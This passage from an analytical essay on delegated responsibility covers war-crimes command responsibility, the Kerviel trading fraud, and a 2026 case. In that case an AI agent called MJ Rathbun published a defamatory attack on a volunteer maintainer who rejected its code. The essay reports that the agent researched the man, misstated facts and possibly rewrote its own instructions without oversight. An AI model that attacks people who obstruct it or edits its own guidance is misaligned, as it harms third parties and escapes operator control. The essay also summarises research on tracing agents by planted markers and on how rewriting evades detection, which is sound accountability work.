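The majority did not decide whether Bemba knew of the crimes, because it thought the question of measures settled the appeal. Its key findings, in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), read almost like a reply to Yamashita's judges. A court must say what the commander should have done in the actual circumstances, judged by what he knew or should have known at the time. It is not enough to list the crimes alongside measures he might have taken. He need not use "every single conceivable measure".

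The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had accepted Bemba's account of his difficulties uncritically and looked at only a fraction of the evidence. He had not pointed to a single investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They also objected to how the majority reviewed the facts. Until then, appeal judges had given some deference to the judges who heard the witnesses, but the majority held that it must overturn any finding that "can reasonably be called into doubt".

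Much of the later criticism concerns the commander's distance from the crimes. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* writes that the majority expected too little of a commander, given that the treaty demands "all" necessary and reasonable measures. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that a general distinction between commanders based on location would let them shirk their duties by staying away. It adds that the trial judges had plainly considered where Bemba was. In *Making sense of command responsibility*, Amnesty International also faults the trial judges for failing to deal properly with the omissions alleged in the charges.

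The majority was right about notice, since a defendant cannot answer an accusation that nobody has made. It was also right that an inquiry's poor results do not prove that ordering it was unreasonable. Its treatment of distance is less convincing. Bemba chose to send his troops abroad, and he could communicate with them throughout, while Yamashita often could not communicate with his. Another of the seven errors the majority found also seems doubtful. The majority reasoned that measures too weak to stop a long crime wave might still have been adequate for the few crimes the prosecutor had proved. But a commander sets rules for a whole force, so it is hard to see how his measures could be adequate against twenty particular rapes and inadequate against the rest.

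Bemba had spent ten years in custody when he was acquitted. The court could not uphold the finding that he had done too little, but it did not find that he had done enough.

### Following orders

Subordinates in such cases often plead superior orders, as Calley did. Before the Second World War many lawyers thought this could be a complete defence. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal rejected it but allowed judges to reduce the sentence. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV, under which an order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

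Article 33 of the Rome Statute is slightly more permissive. An order can excuse a subordinate only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence mainly helps people accused of war crimes. A gunner who shells a house because his officer wrongly tells him it is an enemy command post might qualify. Calley would not, even if everything he said about Medina was true, because shooting infants in a ditch was obviously unlawful.

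The proviso about moral choice concerns coercion more than obedience. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of unarmed men near Srebrenica in 1995. He said that when he refused, his commander told him to line up with the victims. Judges at the Yugoslav tribunal held by three votes to two that such a threat could reduce the sentence for killing innocent people but could not excuse the killing. The Rome Statute has since made duress a possible defence to any crime, subject to strict conditions, but an order without a threat does not have this effect.

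A superior and a subordinate can therefore both be fully guilty of the same killing, and the guilt of one does not reduce the guilt of the other. The superior is guilty because he ordered the crime or failed to stop it, and the subordinate because he carried it out knowing what it was. At Čelebići the judges convicted the guard Esad Landžo of murders and also held Mucić responsible for killings by his guards. If Calley's story was true, it was a reason to convict Medina as well, not to acquit Calley. In the public debate of 1971, many Americans treated the question of who had given the order as the question of which man was guilty.

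### Whose crime is it?

Lawyers still disagree about what a superior is guilty of when he has ordered nothing. Some hold that he is guilty of his subordinates' crimes. Article 28 supports this view because it makes him responsible "for crimes" committed by his forces, and the ICC convicted Bemba of murder and rape. Amnesty International also reads the article as a mode of liability (a way of being responsible for someone else's crime) that deals with specific omissions. Others hold that he is guilty of failing in his own duty, and that the crimes only show how serious the failure was. Judges of the Yugoslav tribunal took this position in several later cases, although their statute did not state it.

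The duty to punish is hard to square with the view that a commander is guilty of the massacre itself. A commander who learns of a massacre a week later and does nothing did not help to bring it about. The problem is worse if he took command after it happened. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges held in 2003, by three to two, that a new commander was not liable for crimes committed before he arrived. Convicting him of the massacre would be absurd, but the ruling looks wrong if his offence is a failure of duty, since he had the same power to punish as any other commander.

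Article 28 adds that the crimes must be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Before hearing Bemba's appeal, the judges asked the parties whether this required causation and, if so, how close the link had to be, but the majority decided the case without answering. One way to show causation is to argue that an earlier failure to punish encouraged later crimes. This argument works for a campaign that lasts months, but not for crimes committed in a single morning, as at My Lai.

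The debate sometimes gives too little weight to what the commander knew. If a commander knows that his men are killing prisoners and could stop them but decides not to, he has chosen for the killing to continue, and it seems fair to convict him of murder. A commander who should have known but did not has been careless, perhaps very seriously, but convicting him of murder mislabels his fault, as Yamashita's lawyers complained.

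Germany's code of international crimes, adopted in 2002, divides the offence along roughly these lines. A superior who knowingly lets subordinates commit a crime faces the same punishment as they do. One who fails to supervise them properly, when he could have foreseen and prevented a crime, commits a separate offence punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to three if he was merely negligent. The generals in Manila found only that Yamashita had failed to control his troops. Under the German code, that finding could not have supported a death sentence or a long prison term.

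## Jérôme Kerviel and Société Générale

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in closing bets that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had placed on European share indices. The bank said he had deceived everyone above him. Kerviel said his superiors had seen his positions and tolerated them while they made money. Yamashita and Bemba stood trial for failing to control their subordinates, whereas Société Générale came to court as the victim of its own employee. Its poor supervision still affected how much of the loss Kerviel had to repay.

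### From turbo warrants to €50 billion

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 in an administrative job and became a junior trader on the Delta One desk in January 2005. He dealt mainly in turbo warrants, which let a client bet on the price of a share or an index while paying only part of that price, and which become void if the price crosses a set barrier. Kerviel quoted prices for the bank's own turbos and had to hedge them by holding an offsetting position, so that the bank would lose little whichever way the market moved. From January 2007 he could also trade competitors' turbos that looked mispriced, again with a hedge. If a warrant became void and left him unhedged, he had a few hours to offset the remaining position.

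Nobody had put this mandate in writing, but the Paris appeal court found in 2012 that Kerviel's annual appraisals had made it clear enough. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, quotes that judgment at length. The appraisals never mentioned directional positions, which are unhedged bets that a price will rise or fall. The whole desk also had a limit of €125 million on the market risk it could carry overnight. Kerviel said at his first trial that he had gone "too far" in his mandate, though he thought it vague.

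Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, dates Kerviel's first fraudulent trades to 2005 and values those positions at no more than €15 million until February 2006. In 2007 he moved on to index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a share index at a fixed price on a later date. Futures require only a deposit, and the bank paid the deposits for all its trading together, so his deposits did not stand out. He twice bet that the market would fall, with positions that reached €28 billion in June and €30 billion in October. At one point he was losing €2.5 billion, but he ended the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet on a rise by buying futures worth €49 billion, when the bank's capital was about €31 billion.

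His managers watched the desk's net position, meaning its bets minus its hedges, so he invented hedges. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades of this kind. He often gave them a distant start date, because banks confirm such trades with the other party only a few days before the start, and he cancelled them before then. To hide profits, he recorded pairs of fictitious trades at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he entered a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million. He also forged seven e-mails to support his answers to colleagues' questions. He had worked in the middle office, which processes and checks traders' deals, and knew how its checks worked.

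The fraud came to light when accounting staff questioned the fictitious trades that hid Kerviel's profit for 2007. By 20 January the bank had found the €49 billion position, and it sold nearly all of it over the next three days in falling markets. It lost €6.4 billion on the sale, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his 2007 profit. Kerviel's lawyers argued that the position had been down only €2.7 billion shortly before the sale and that the bank's haste had added the rest. The appeal court replied that banking rules required €20 billion of extra capital for the position, so the bank could not lawfully keep it. It added that waiting until October would have cost more than €18 billion. Nobody could have known the October figure in January, but the capital requirement is a good answer to the lawyers' argument.

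### What his superiors saw

Kerviel said he had made money "in full view of everyone". That was true of his smaller bets. From November 2004 he and his manager exchanged e-mails about directional positions that he opened and closed within a day, which had nothing to do with his assignment. In July 2005 the manager discovered an unhedged overnight position in shares of the insurer Allianz, worth €10 million according to the inspectors and €15 million according to the appeal court. Kerviel received an oral warning that he could lose his job, and the €500,000 profit did not count towards his bonus. Yet a month later, according to the manager, Kerviel's limit for intraday bets rose from €1 million to €5 million. By 2007 a colleague had seen him place intraday bets of €30 million to €50 million with management's knowledge.

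There were also many signs of the larger positions. The trade-press article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* counts 93 alerts. The most important failures in 2007 and early 2008 included these:

- Kerviel had no direct manager from 12 January to 1 April 2007, and he approved his own main results for March. By the end of that month he had built up a futures position of €5.5 billion.
- The accounts for March and April 2007 showed discrepancies of €94 million and €142.8 million. Kerviel blamed a software problem with void warrants, and the controllers believed him.
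- In October an overnight bet on three shares took the desk €10 million over its limit. Kerviel answered the risk department's e-mail himself, and his manager did not investigate.
- In November the futures exchange Eurex asked about 6,000 contracts on the German DAX index, worth about €1.2 billion, that he had bought in two hours. The compliance department passed the questions to Kerviel, who replied with invented figures.
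- He declared €25 million in profit for 2007 from trading competitors' turbos. The inspectors later calculated that this had earned about €3 million.

In January 2008 Éric Cordelle, Kerviel's manager since April 2007, noticed a cash surplus of €1.4 billion in Kerviel's accounts and asked him to lend it out. Cordelle didn't ask where the money had come from. Kerviel said he concluded from this that Cordelle knew it was profit, while Cordelle said he had no reason to suspect that. Both may have been telling the truth. Cordelle had no trading background and had received two hours' training on the database that held Kerviel's trades. The defence claimed that anyone could find the positions there "in three clicks". A manager in the bank's IT department said only someone who knew what to look for could do this, since Kerviel's accounts contained 100,000 futures trades for 2007 alone.

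Christian Noyer, the governor of the Bank of France, told the French Senate that none of Société Générale's controls seemed to have worked as they should, according to Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*. The inspectors were less critical of the control staff, who had mostly followed their procedures. But those procedures did not require anyone to check cancelled trades or the total size of a trader's positions. If the staff did what the rules required, more of the fault lies with the managers responsible for them.

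### Did they know?

Kerviel's own statements are the best evidence that his superiors did not know about the billions. He told the investigating magistrate that if he had not hidden his position, "they would probably have made me cut" it. He said he had been open about intraday bets of 400 or 500 contracts, but had told nobody about some twenty bets of up to 6,000 or 7,000. Nor, he said, had he discussed his strategy for January 2008 with any of his three immediate superiors. He wrote to a friend that he was "in the shit" when Eurex asked its questions in November, and answered "yes, in jail" when the friend suggested a holiday in December.

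His bonus also suggests that his superiors didn't know. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that he received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that. The appeal court thought this would have been very ungrateful treatment if his superiors had known that he had made €1.4 billion, as much as the whole equity derivatives division. Profit also could not explain why anyone would have tolerated his losses in the spring of 2007. Kerviel replied that his superiors would have lost their own jobs if the losses had come out. That might explain why someone already implicated would stay silent, but Cordelle arrived only in April and had no earlier mistake to cover up.

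Kerviel also changed his story. He first accepted that the bank had known nothing, then said that it must have known, and by 2012 claimed that its leaders had used him since 2006 to disguise losses on American mortgages. The main witness for this theory, who worked at the bank's brokerage subsidiary, Fimat, had noticed large trades that mirrored Kerviel's, but these turned out to be the bank's sales of his position.

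*Mission Green* is not an independent source, since the bank had good reason to want its managers found unaware of what Kerviel was doing. The inspectors could not question his first manager, who had left, or his trading assistant, who was involved in the criminal investigation. But the inspectors criticised the managers harshly, and their central finding fits Kerviel's forgeries and admissions, so it does not depend on the managers' denials.

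The assistant's role is the most awkward part of the bank's account. He worked in the operations division and was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel, but he entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. On 31 December 2007 he e-mailed Kerviel a figure of €1,464,129,513, very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors suspected collusion. The assistant said he had known nothing of the unhedged positions, and the appeal court held that Kerviel alone had devised and carried out the fraud. Even if the assistant did know, he could not have authorised the trades, and his knowledge would not show that Kerviel's superiors had accepted them.

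### When tolerance becomes authority

A superior who sees a breach and says nothing may approve of it, may not understand it, or may prefer not to ask, and the delegate cannot easily tell which. Under the American Law Institute's test of reasonable belief, Kerviel could fairly claim authority for the small intraday bets, because his manager had discussed them with him and had raised his limit soon after catching him in a more serious breach. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* quotes the inspectors' complaint that his immediate supervisor had shown "an inappropriate degree of tolerance". Jean-Pierre Mustier, an executive seven levels above Kerviel, told the court that any tolerance had been a mistake. But a junior trader normally learns what the bank wants from his manager, not from someone so far above him.

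The appeal court held that the tolerance covered intraday bets of up to 300 to 500 contracts, but not the positions worth billions that Kerviel held for weeks. This is convincing, because the larger bets could have ruined the bank and Kerviel would have had little reason to invent hedges if he had believed that his superiors accepted them. Unlike Lavelle's superiors, who received accurate reports alongside the false ones, nobody above Kerviel received accurate reports of his positions.

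The boundary of Kerviel's authority would have been much harder to draw if he had been more open. The inspectors found no formal record of his intraday limits, which rose as the desk grew. If Cordelle had watched him place a €600 million bet and said nothing, a court would have had no document showing whether the bet was within his limits. Such tolerance can also suit a principal, who keeps the profits from successful breaches and can cite the written rule if one loses money. A principal who wants to rely on a limit therefore needs to enforce it even when breaking it is profitable.

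### Full guilt and a small share of the loss

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2010 | Paris criminal court | Convicted Kerviel and ordered him to repay €4.9 billion |
| 24 October 2012 | Paris appeal court | Confirmed the conviction and the damages |
| 19 March 2014 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the conviction but quashed the damages |
| 7 June 2016 | Employment tribunal | Held his dismissal unfair |
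| 23 September 2016 | Versailles appeal court | Cut the damages to €1 million |
| 19 December 2018 | Paris appeal court | Held his dismissal justified |
| 17 March 2021 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the ruling on his dismissal |

Kerviel was convicted of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in a computer system. In 2012 the appeal court sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and set the damages at €4,915,610,154. The court accepted that the bank's negligence had contributed to the loss, and noted that the banking regulator had fined the bank €4 million. But it held that the law did not allow a victim's negligence to reduce the damages for an intentional property offence.

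In 2014 the Cour de cassation rejected that rule. It held that when several people's faults contribute to a loss, each is liable for a share, which the lower courts must assess. Le Club des juristes (2016) called this one of the most remarkable reversals in French criminal case law in decades.

The Versailles court then had to divide the loss. In passages recorded by the Cour de cassation (2021), which Kerviel's lawyers later relied on, the judges attributed the bank's failings to "managerial choices" that favoured risk-taking for profit, and said its faults had played a "major and determining role" in the loss. According to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016), they also said that, however cunning Kerviel had been, the loss could not have happened without the bank's inadequate controls. They kept the total at €4.9 billion but held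 him only partially responsible and ordered him to pay €1 million.

These rulings are consistent. Under French law, a person commits breach of trust only if the principal does not know how he is abusing his mandate, so the bank's ignorance was part of the case against Kerviel. In deciding who should pay, the judges could also consider whether the bank should have known, and they could hold its ignorance against it. The bank's carelessness did not reduce Kerviel's guilt, because his forgeries were still deliberate, but a court could divide the financial loss between them. This dispute was between principal and delegate; an outsider harmed by the trades might have been able to claim from the bank through vicarious liability.

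The judges were right to make the bank bear most of the loss. It had let the desk grow faster than its controls, and ordinary checks would have stopped Kerviel much earlier. The €1 million award against him is harder to defend as a measure of fault, because he designed the fraud and the award is only about 0.02 per cent of the loss. His lawyers had argued that the original award would take everything he would ever own, and the judges may have chosen a sum that one person could conceivably pay. A larger award would have made little practical difference to the bank.

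Taxpayers also bore part of the loss, because the bank had deducted it from its taxable profits. *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund over its responsibility* (Orange) put the benefit at €2.2 billion. On the day of the Versailles judgment, the finance and budget ministers asked the tax authority to examine what the ruling meant for the bank's tax position (Ministère de l'Economie et des Finances, *Michel Sapin et Christian Eckert demandent à l'Administration fiscale d'examiner le dossier*, 2016).

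The employment courts disagreed about what the bank had known. A French employer normally has two months to begin disciplinary action after learning of misconduct. In June 2016 the tribunal held that the bank had acted too late, which implied that the bank had known of the misconduct well before January 2008. The tribunal awarded Kerviel several sums, including €100,000 for unfair dismissal and €20,000 for the humiliating way the bank dismissed him (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2018).

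The appeal court reversed the tribunal's decision because of an earlier judgment rather than a new assessment of the evidence. The criminal courts had already found that the bank did not know, and that finding bound the employment courts. The appeal court held that Kerviel had committed serious misconduct, but not the gravest kind, which requires an intention to harm the employer; he had wanted a larger bonus and a better career. The Cour de cassation agreed in 2021 that the bank's failings did not make his misconduct less serious.

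## The MJ Rathbun agent and its operator, 2026

Kerviel's managers could say that he had hidden his trades from them, but the operator of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had told the agent not to ask. In February 2026 the agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Six days later the operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. The operator's earlier messages to the agent would probably show whether the denial is true, but only a few short extracts are public.

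### A rejected code change

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying that matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month and that coding agents are flooding such projects with poor contributions. The maintainers had therefore begun to require that all new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

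On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* keeps a copy of the request, which would have replaced one command with another that took 24 to 36 per cent less time in Shambaugh's own benchmarks. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, explains that he had found the improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took longer than making the change would have. He closed the request. In a comment copied by a user of the discussion site Lemmy, he noted that the account's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for human contributors. OpenClaw is software for running AI agents on a personal computer or a rented server.

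The agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had published a 1,100-word post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. The post appeared 30 to 40 minutes after the rejection, according to Longterm Wiki, and the AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February. It opened by claiming that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent had also researched him online and got some of the facts wrong.

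The agent later published an apology but left the attack up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers afterwards decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have refused the code from anyone.

### What the operator admitted

Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, scheduled its own work and kept a blog so that the operator could read about what it did instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said the only guidance after the matplotlib post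 drew complaints was "you should act more professional".

The operator denied instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reviewing the post. Another denial is missing the word "not" in Shambaugh's reproduction: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Given the surrounding sentences, this is very probably a typo. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

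The operator's account is weak testimony by the four tests of a record. The operator wrote it after a public outcry, had an obvious interest in denying having given the agent an order, and stayed anonymous. Posting it on the agent's blog proved that the operator controlled the blog and that a human could publish there, but not that the account was true.

The agent's transcripts would be far better evidence, but the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, but shutting it down did not require erasing its machine. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so each would have only part of the exchange.

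### Three explanations and a 59-hour run

Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent acted autonomously at 75 per cent, meaning that it wrote and published the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives 20 per cent to the possibility that the operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved. He gives the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that a human posing as an agent wrote the post or produced it in an ordinary chat session.

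Humans do sometimes pose as AI agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. 404 Media, which calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent", makes a similar point about the site. These are reasons to take seriously the idea that a human was posing as Rathbun, but they don't show who was behind the account.

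Using a method a reader had sent him, Shambaugh plotted the account's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this 59-hour run. He called the pattern "good evidence" that the agent was acting autonomously.

How good it is depends on the alternative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a convenient form for comparing two hypotheses:

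odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Evidence that both hypotheses predict equally well has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

The figures below are invented for illustration. In them, an autonomous agent and a directed one start out equally likely, and an impostor starts out half as likely as either.

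| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of a 59-hour run if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 40% | 0.90 | 52.6% |
| Directed agent | 40% | 0.80 | 46.8% |
| Human impostor | 20% | 0.02 | 0.6% |

The prior odds favored an autonomous agent over an impostor by 2 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.02, or 45, so the odds become 90 to 1. The ratio is this high because a person needs sleep, and few would bother to fake two and a half days of routine coding. The ratio between an autonomous agent and a directed one is only 1.125, so those odds barely move from even. An operator could type "write something about this man" in a few seconds, and the agent would spend the other 59 hours just as it would have anyway. Shambaugh's evidence therefore shows that software was doing the work, but it does very little to establish whether anyone had told it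 to attack him.

It also leaves room for a mixed case, in which a real agent did the coding and a human wrote a single post. The writing style is evidence against this. Shambaugh found that the agent's posts had many habits of AI text, such as dashes, bold type and short lead-in questions, and thought that the agent had researched and written them faster than a person could have. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambles and contains spelling mistakes. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that the operator pasted it in from a word processor. These differences suggest that the agent wrote the posts, but they don't show whether the operator told it to.

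### Autonomous or directed?

Little of the remaining evidence clearly favours either of the two main hypotheses. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks does not fit an operator who enjoyed trolling. But an operator who ordered the attack and then got scared might also have wanted an apology. The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had corrected it only after the incident. In the same comment, it claimed to have deployed itself and to have given itself this guidance, so Shambaugh sensibly gave the comment little weight.

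Shambaugh counts the operator's six-day delay as evidence of a directed attack, because an operator who regretted an accident would have come forward sooner. The delay is some evidence, but weak, since a careless operator facing public anger also had reason to hide. An unknown person created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, which could suggest a profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely responsible.

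By his figures, an autonomous attack is 3.75 times as likely as a directed one. Someone who started with even odds would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 3.75 to agree with him. That ratio seems a little high for evidence this ambiguous, unless one trusts the operator or already thinks such agents often behave this way. One also can't simply multiply the ratios for separate items, because some items depend on each other. For instance, the agent's blog carried a copy of its configuration file that largely matches the operator's copy, but the operator could have supplied both.

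### The configuration as an indirect instruction

OpenClaw agents keep no memory between sessions and rely on stored files, including a personality file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's copy opened by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It also contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary", and an instruction to champion free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited the agent from being an asshole or leaking anything private, and ended with "Everything else is fair game."

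This was an indirect instruction. It shaped how the agent would handle situations the file's author had never considered, including a maintainer's refusal, but it did not order the agent to attack Shambaugh. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. The blogger Theahura, whom he quotes, called it "a very tame configuration".

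If a human employee had received the same file, it would be hard to say whether the post fell within the mandate. The line about pushing back supports the post, but the rule against being an asshole counts against it. An employee who noticed the conflict could have asked the boss, whereas this agent's operator had told it not to ask.

Shambaugh splits the autonomous hypothesis by who made the file combative. In one version, the operator wrote it largely as published, and the attack was a predictable result. Phrases such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" contain mistakes that a person is more likely to make than a language model. The file also required the agent to tell its user about any changes, so the operator should have heard of them.

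In the other version, the agent gradually rewrote its own file. The default SOUL.md invites the agent to do this as it learns "who you are", and many of the lines resemble AI writing. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

The free-speech line fits this account badly because it contains one of the misspellings that look human. The operator may have written it and forgotten, or the agent may have copied it from somewhere. There was also little time for gradual change. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, judged from the agent's website that the attack came within four days of the agent's deployment, though an agent that works day and night can edit a file many times in that time. Shambaugh gives no separate odds for the two versions, but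 suspects that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added others.

Shambaugh's categories also changed. Before the operator came forward, he treated an instruction in the file to retaliate as a form of human prompting. In his final list, an operator who wrote a combative file still counts as having run an autonomous agent. "Push back when necessary" is somewhere between these two cases, so the 75 per cent figure depends partly on how one classifies the file.

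### The operator's responsibility

If the operator asked for the attack, or read it and let it go out, the attack was the operator's act, just as the false letter was the owner's act when she dictated it. A human who posed as an agent would be equally responsible, and would also have lied about who was speaking.

If the operator wrote the combative file but did not order the attack, the fault is negligence. The operator told an agent to push back against people, gave it a place to publish and repeatedly refused to be consulted. "You respond, dont ask me" has the same effect as the owner's "don't bother me with the details". The operator may not have foreseen a personal attack, but running the agent on an isolated machine without access to the operator's own accounts shows an expectation that it might do some kind of damage. As a reader on Hacker News pointed out, these precautions protected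 only the operator. The operator had also considered the maintainers, and wrote that "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account". The operator is clearly to blame if blame requires only a general belief that harm is possible, and less clearly if it requires foreseeing this particular kind of harm.

An operator whose agent rewrote a milder file had less warning. OpenClaw's developers share some of the fault in that case, because they included the invitation to self-edit in their default file. But the operator still let an agent with a public blog change its own instructions without checking the results, even though the whole file takes about two minutes to read.

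These distinctions matter much less for what happened after the post appeared. The operator said the agent passed on the complaints about it. The operator could then have taken the post down and switched the agent off, but left the agent running for six days. During that time, it continued to submit code to other projects, and Shambaugh publicly asked its owner to get in touch. The agent made no further attacks, so most of the added harm came from leaving the first one online. The operator never explained the delay, but Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to stop it.

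The operator did not ratify the post by telling the agent to "act more professional", because that instruction did not adopt the post as the operator's own. It was closer to Malinovsky's rebuke to Pliyev for being "too hasty". But Major Anderson was already dead when Malinovsky sent that rebuke, whereas the operator could still have deleted the post. The operator is to blame for letting the attack continue, whoever started it. Whether a court would award damages for that is a separate question.

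The agent defended its operator in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes. It argued that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, and asked what an operator can do "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can turn the agent off, which is more control than any employer has over an employee.

### Does it matter who started it?

Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." He is right, and because the machine was deleted, it is hard to establish whether the agent acted autonomously. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that it is trivial to prompt one into such behaviour while keeping full control. Feenberg added that an AI can no more take responsibility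 than a typewriter can, so any blame belongs to the human. The comparison suits a directed attack better than an autonomous one, because a typewriter does not choose what to write.

Shambaugh replies that the exact origin matters less than people think. If someone ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. If nobody did, software attacked a man because he obstructed it. He writes that in both cases such attacks are "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". The origin does largely not matter to the victim, since the damage is the same and there is nobody to complain to.

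A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as "ag" objected that it matters a great deal who did it, because people who deliberately abuse AI tools can pass the results off as innocent errors. The reader is right about blame, since one of Shambaugh's two main hypotheses implies carelessness and the other implies deliberate harassment. The hypotheses also call for different precautions, because safer default settings would help a careless operator but would not stop a malicious one. Shambaugh wrote on Hacker News that unprompted behaviour would be worse than deliberate steering, so he evidently thinks the origin matters for some purposes.

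The same reader suggested that the operator might have asked for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a "hit piece". The operator would then have ordered a reply, and the agent would have chosen to make it a personal attack. This scenario doesn't clearly fit any of Shambaugh's three hypotheses, though instructions commonly go wrong this way.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Shambaugh called for rules that would make operators liable for their agents and let others trace an agent to its operator. Later that year, *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presented a method for the tracing. The paper starts from the fact that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the language model. The victim sees what the agent does, but not who runs it. The vendor has logs of the text going in and out, linked to a customer's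 account, but does not see what the agent does elsewhere.

Their method connects the two through a planted marker:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it.
2. It records when the agent reads it.
3. It asks each vendor to search its logs from around that time for the marker.
4. The vendor finds the matching accounts and can warn or suspend them, or pass the results to investigators.

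An unusual reference code in a GitHub comment might have been enough for Rathbun, because the agent regularly checked for replies. In the tests, a simple text search found every such code planted in a conversation, but some codes on web pages disappeared when software summarised the page before the model read it.

An operator who wants to avoid detection can filter out odd-looking codes. For such cases, the researchers plant a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page, and use a trained classifier to look for them. In the results below, they planted five features and counted a match if the classifier found at least three for conversations or at least four for the other two settings.

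| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low wrong-match rate in the last column can flag many innocent conversations. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active when the vendor searches, and one of them belongs to the agent. A wrong-match rate of 1.5 per cent would flag about 150 innocent conversations. Before the search, the odds that any given conversation is the agent's are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies those odds by about 64, to roughly 1 to 156. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a ranked list for people to review. With a stricter setting of nine planted features and a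 threshold of six, wrong matches among conversations fell to 0.2 per cent, but the search found only 79 per cent of the marked ones.

The tests also somewhat overstate how well the method works. A language model generated the conversations, and the wrong-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. In practice, the method works only if vendors keep logs and agree to search them, and it cannot identify an operator who runs a model on their own hardware. Rathbun's operator used several vendors, so an investigator would have had to approach each of them.

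A match identifies an account but doesn't show who thought of the act. However, a vendor that found Rathbun's sessions might also have had the evidence the operator deleted, in a copy that neither the operator nor the agent could alter. The vendor's record of inputs should contain anything the operator typed to the agent before the attack. If the agent had rewritten SOUL.md, the commands should appear among the model's outputs, whereas if the operator had edited the file by hand, the new lines would appear in the next session's input without any such commands before them.

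## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

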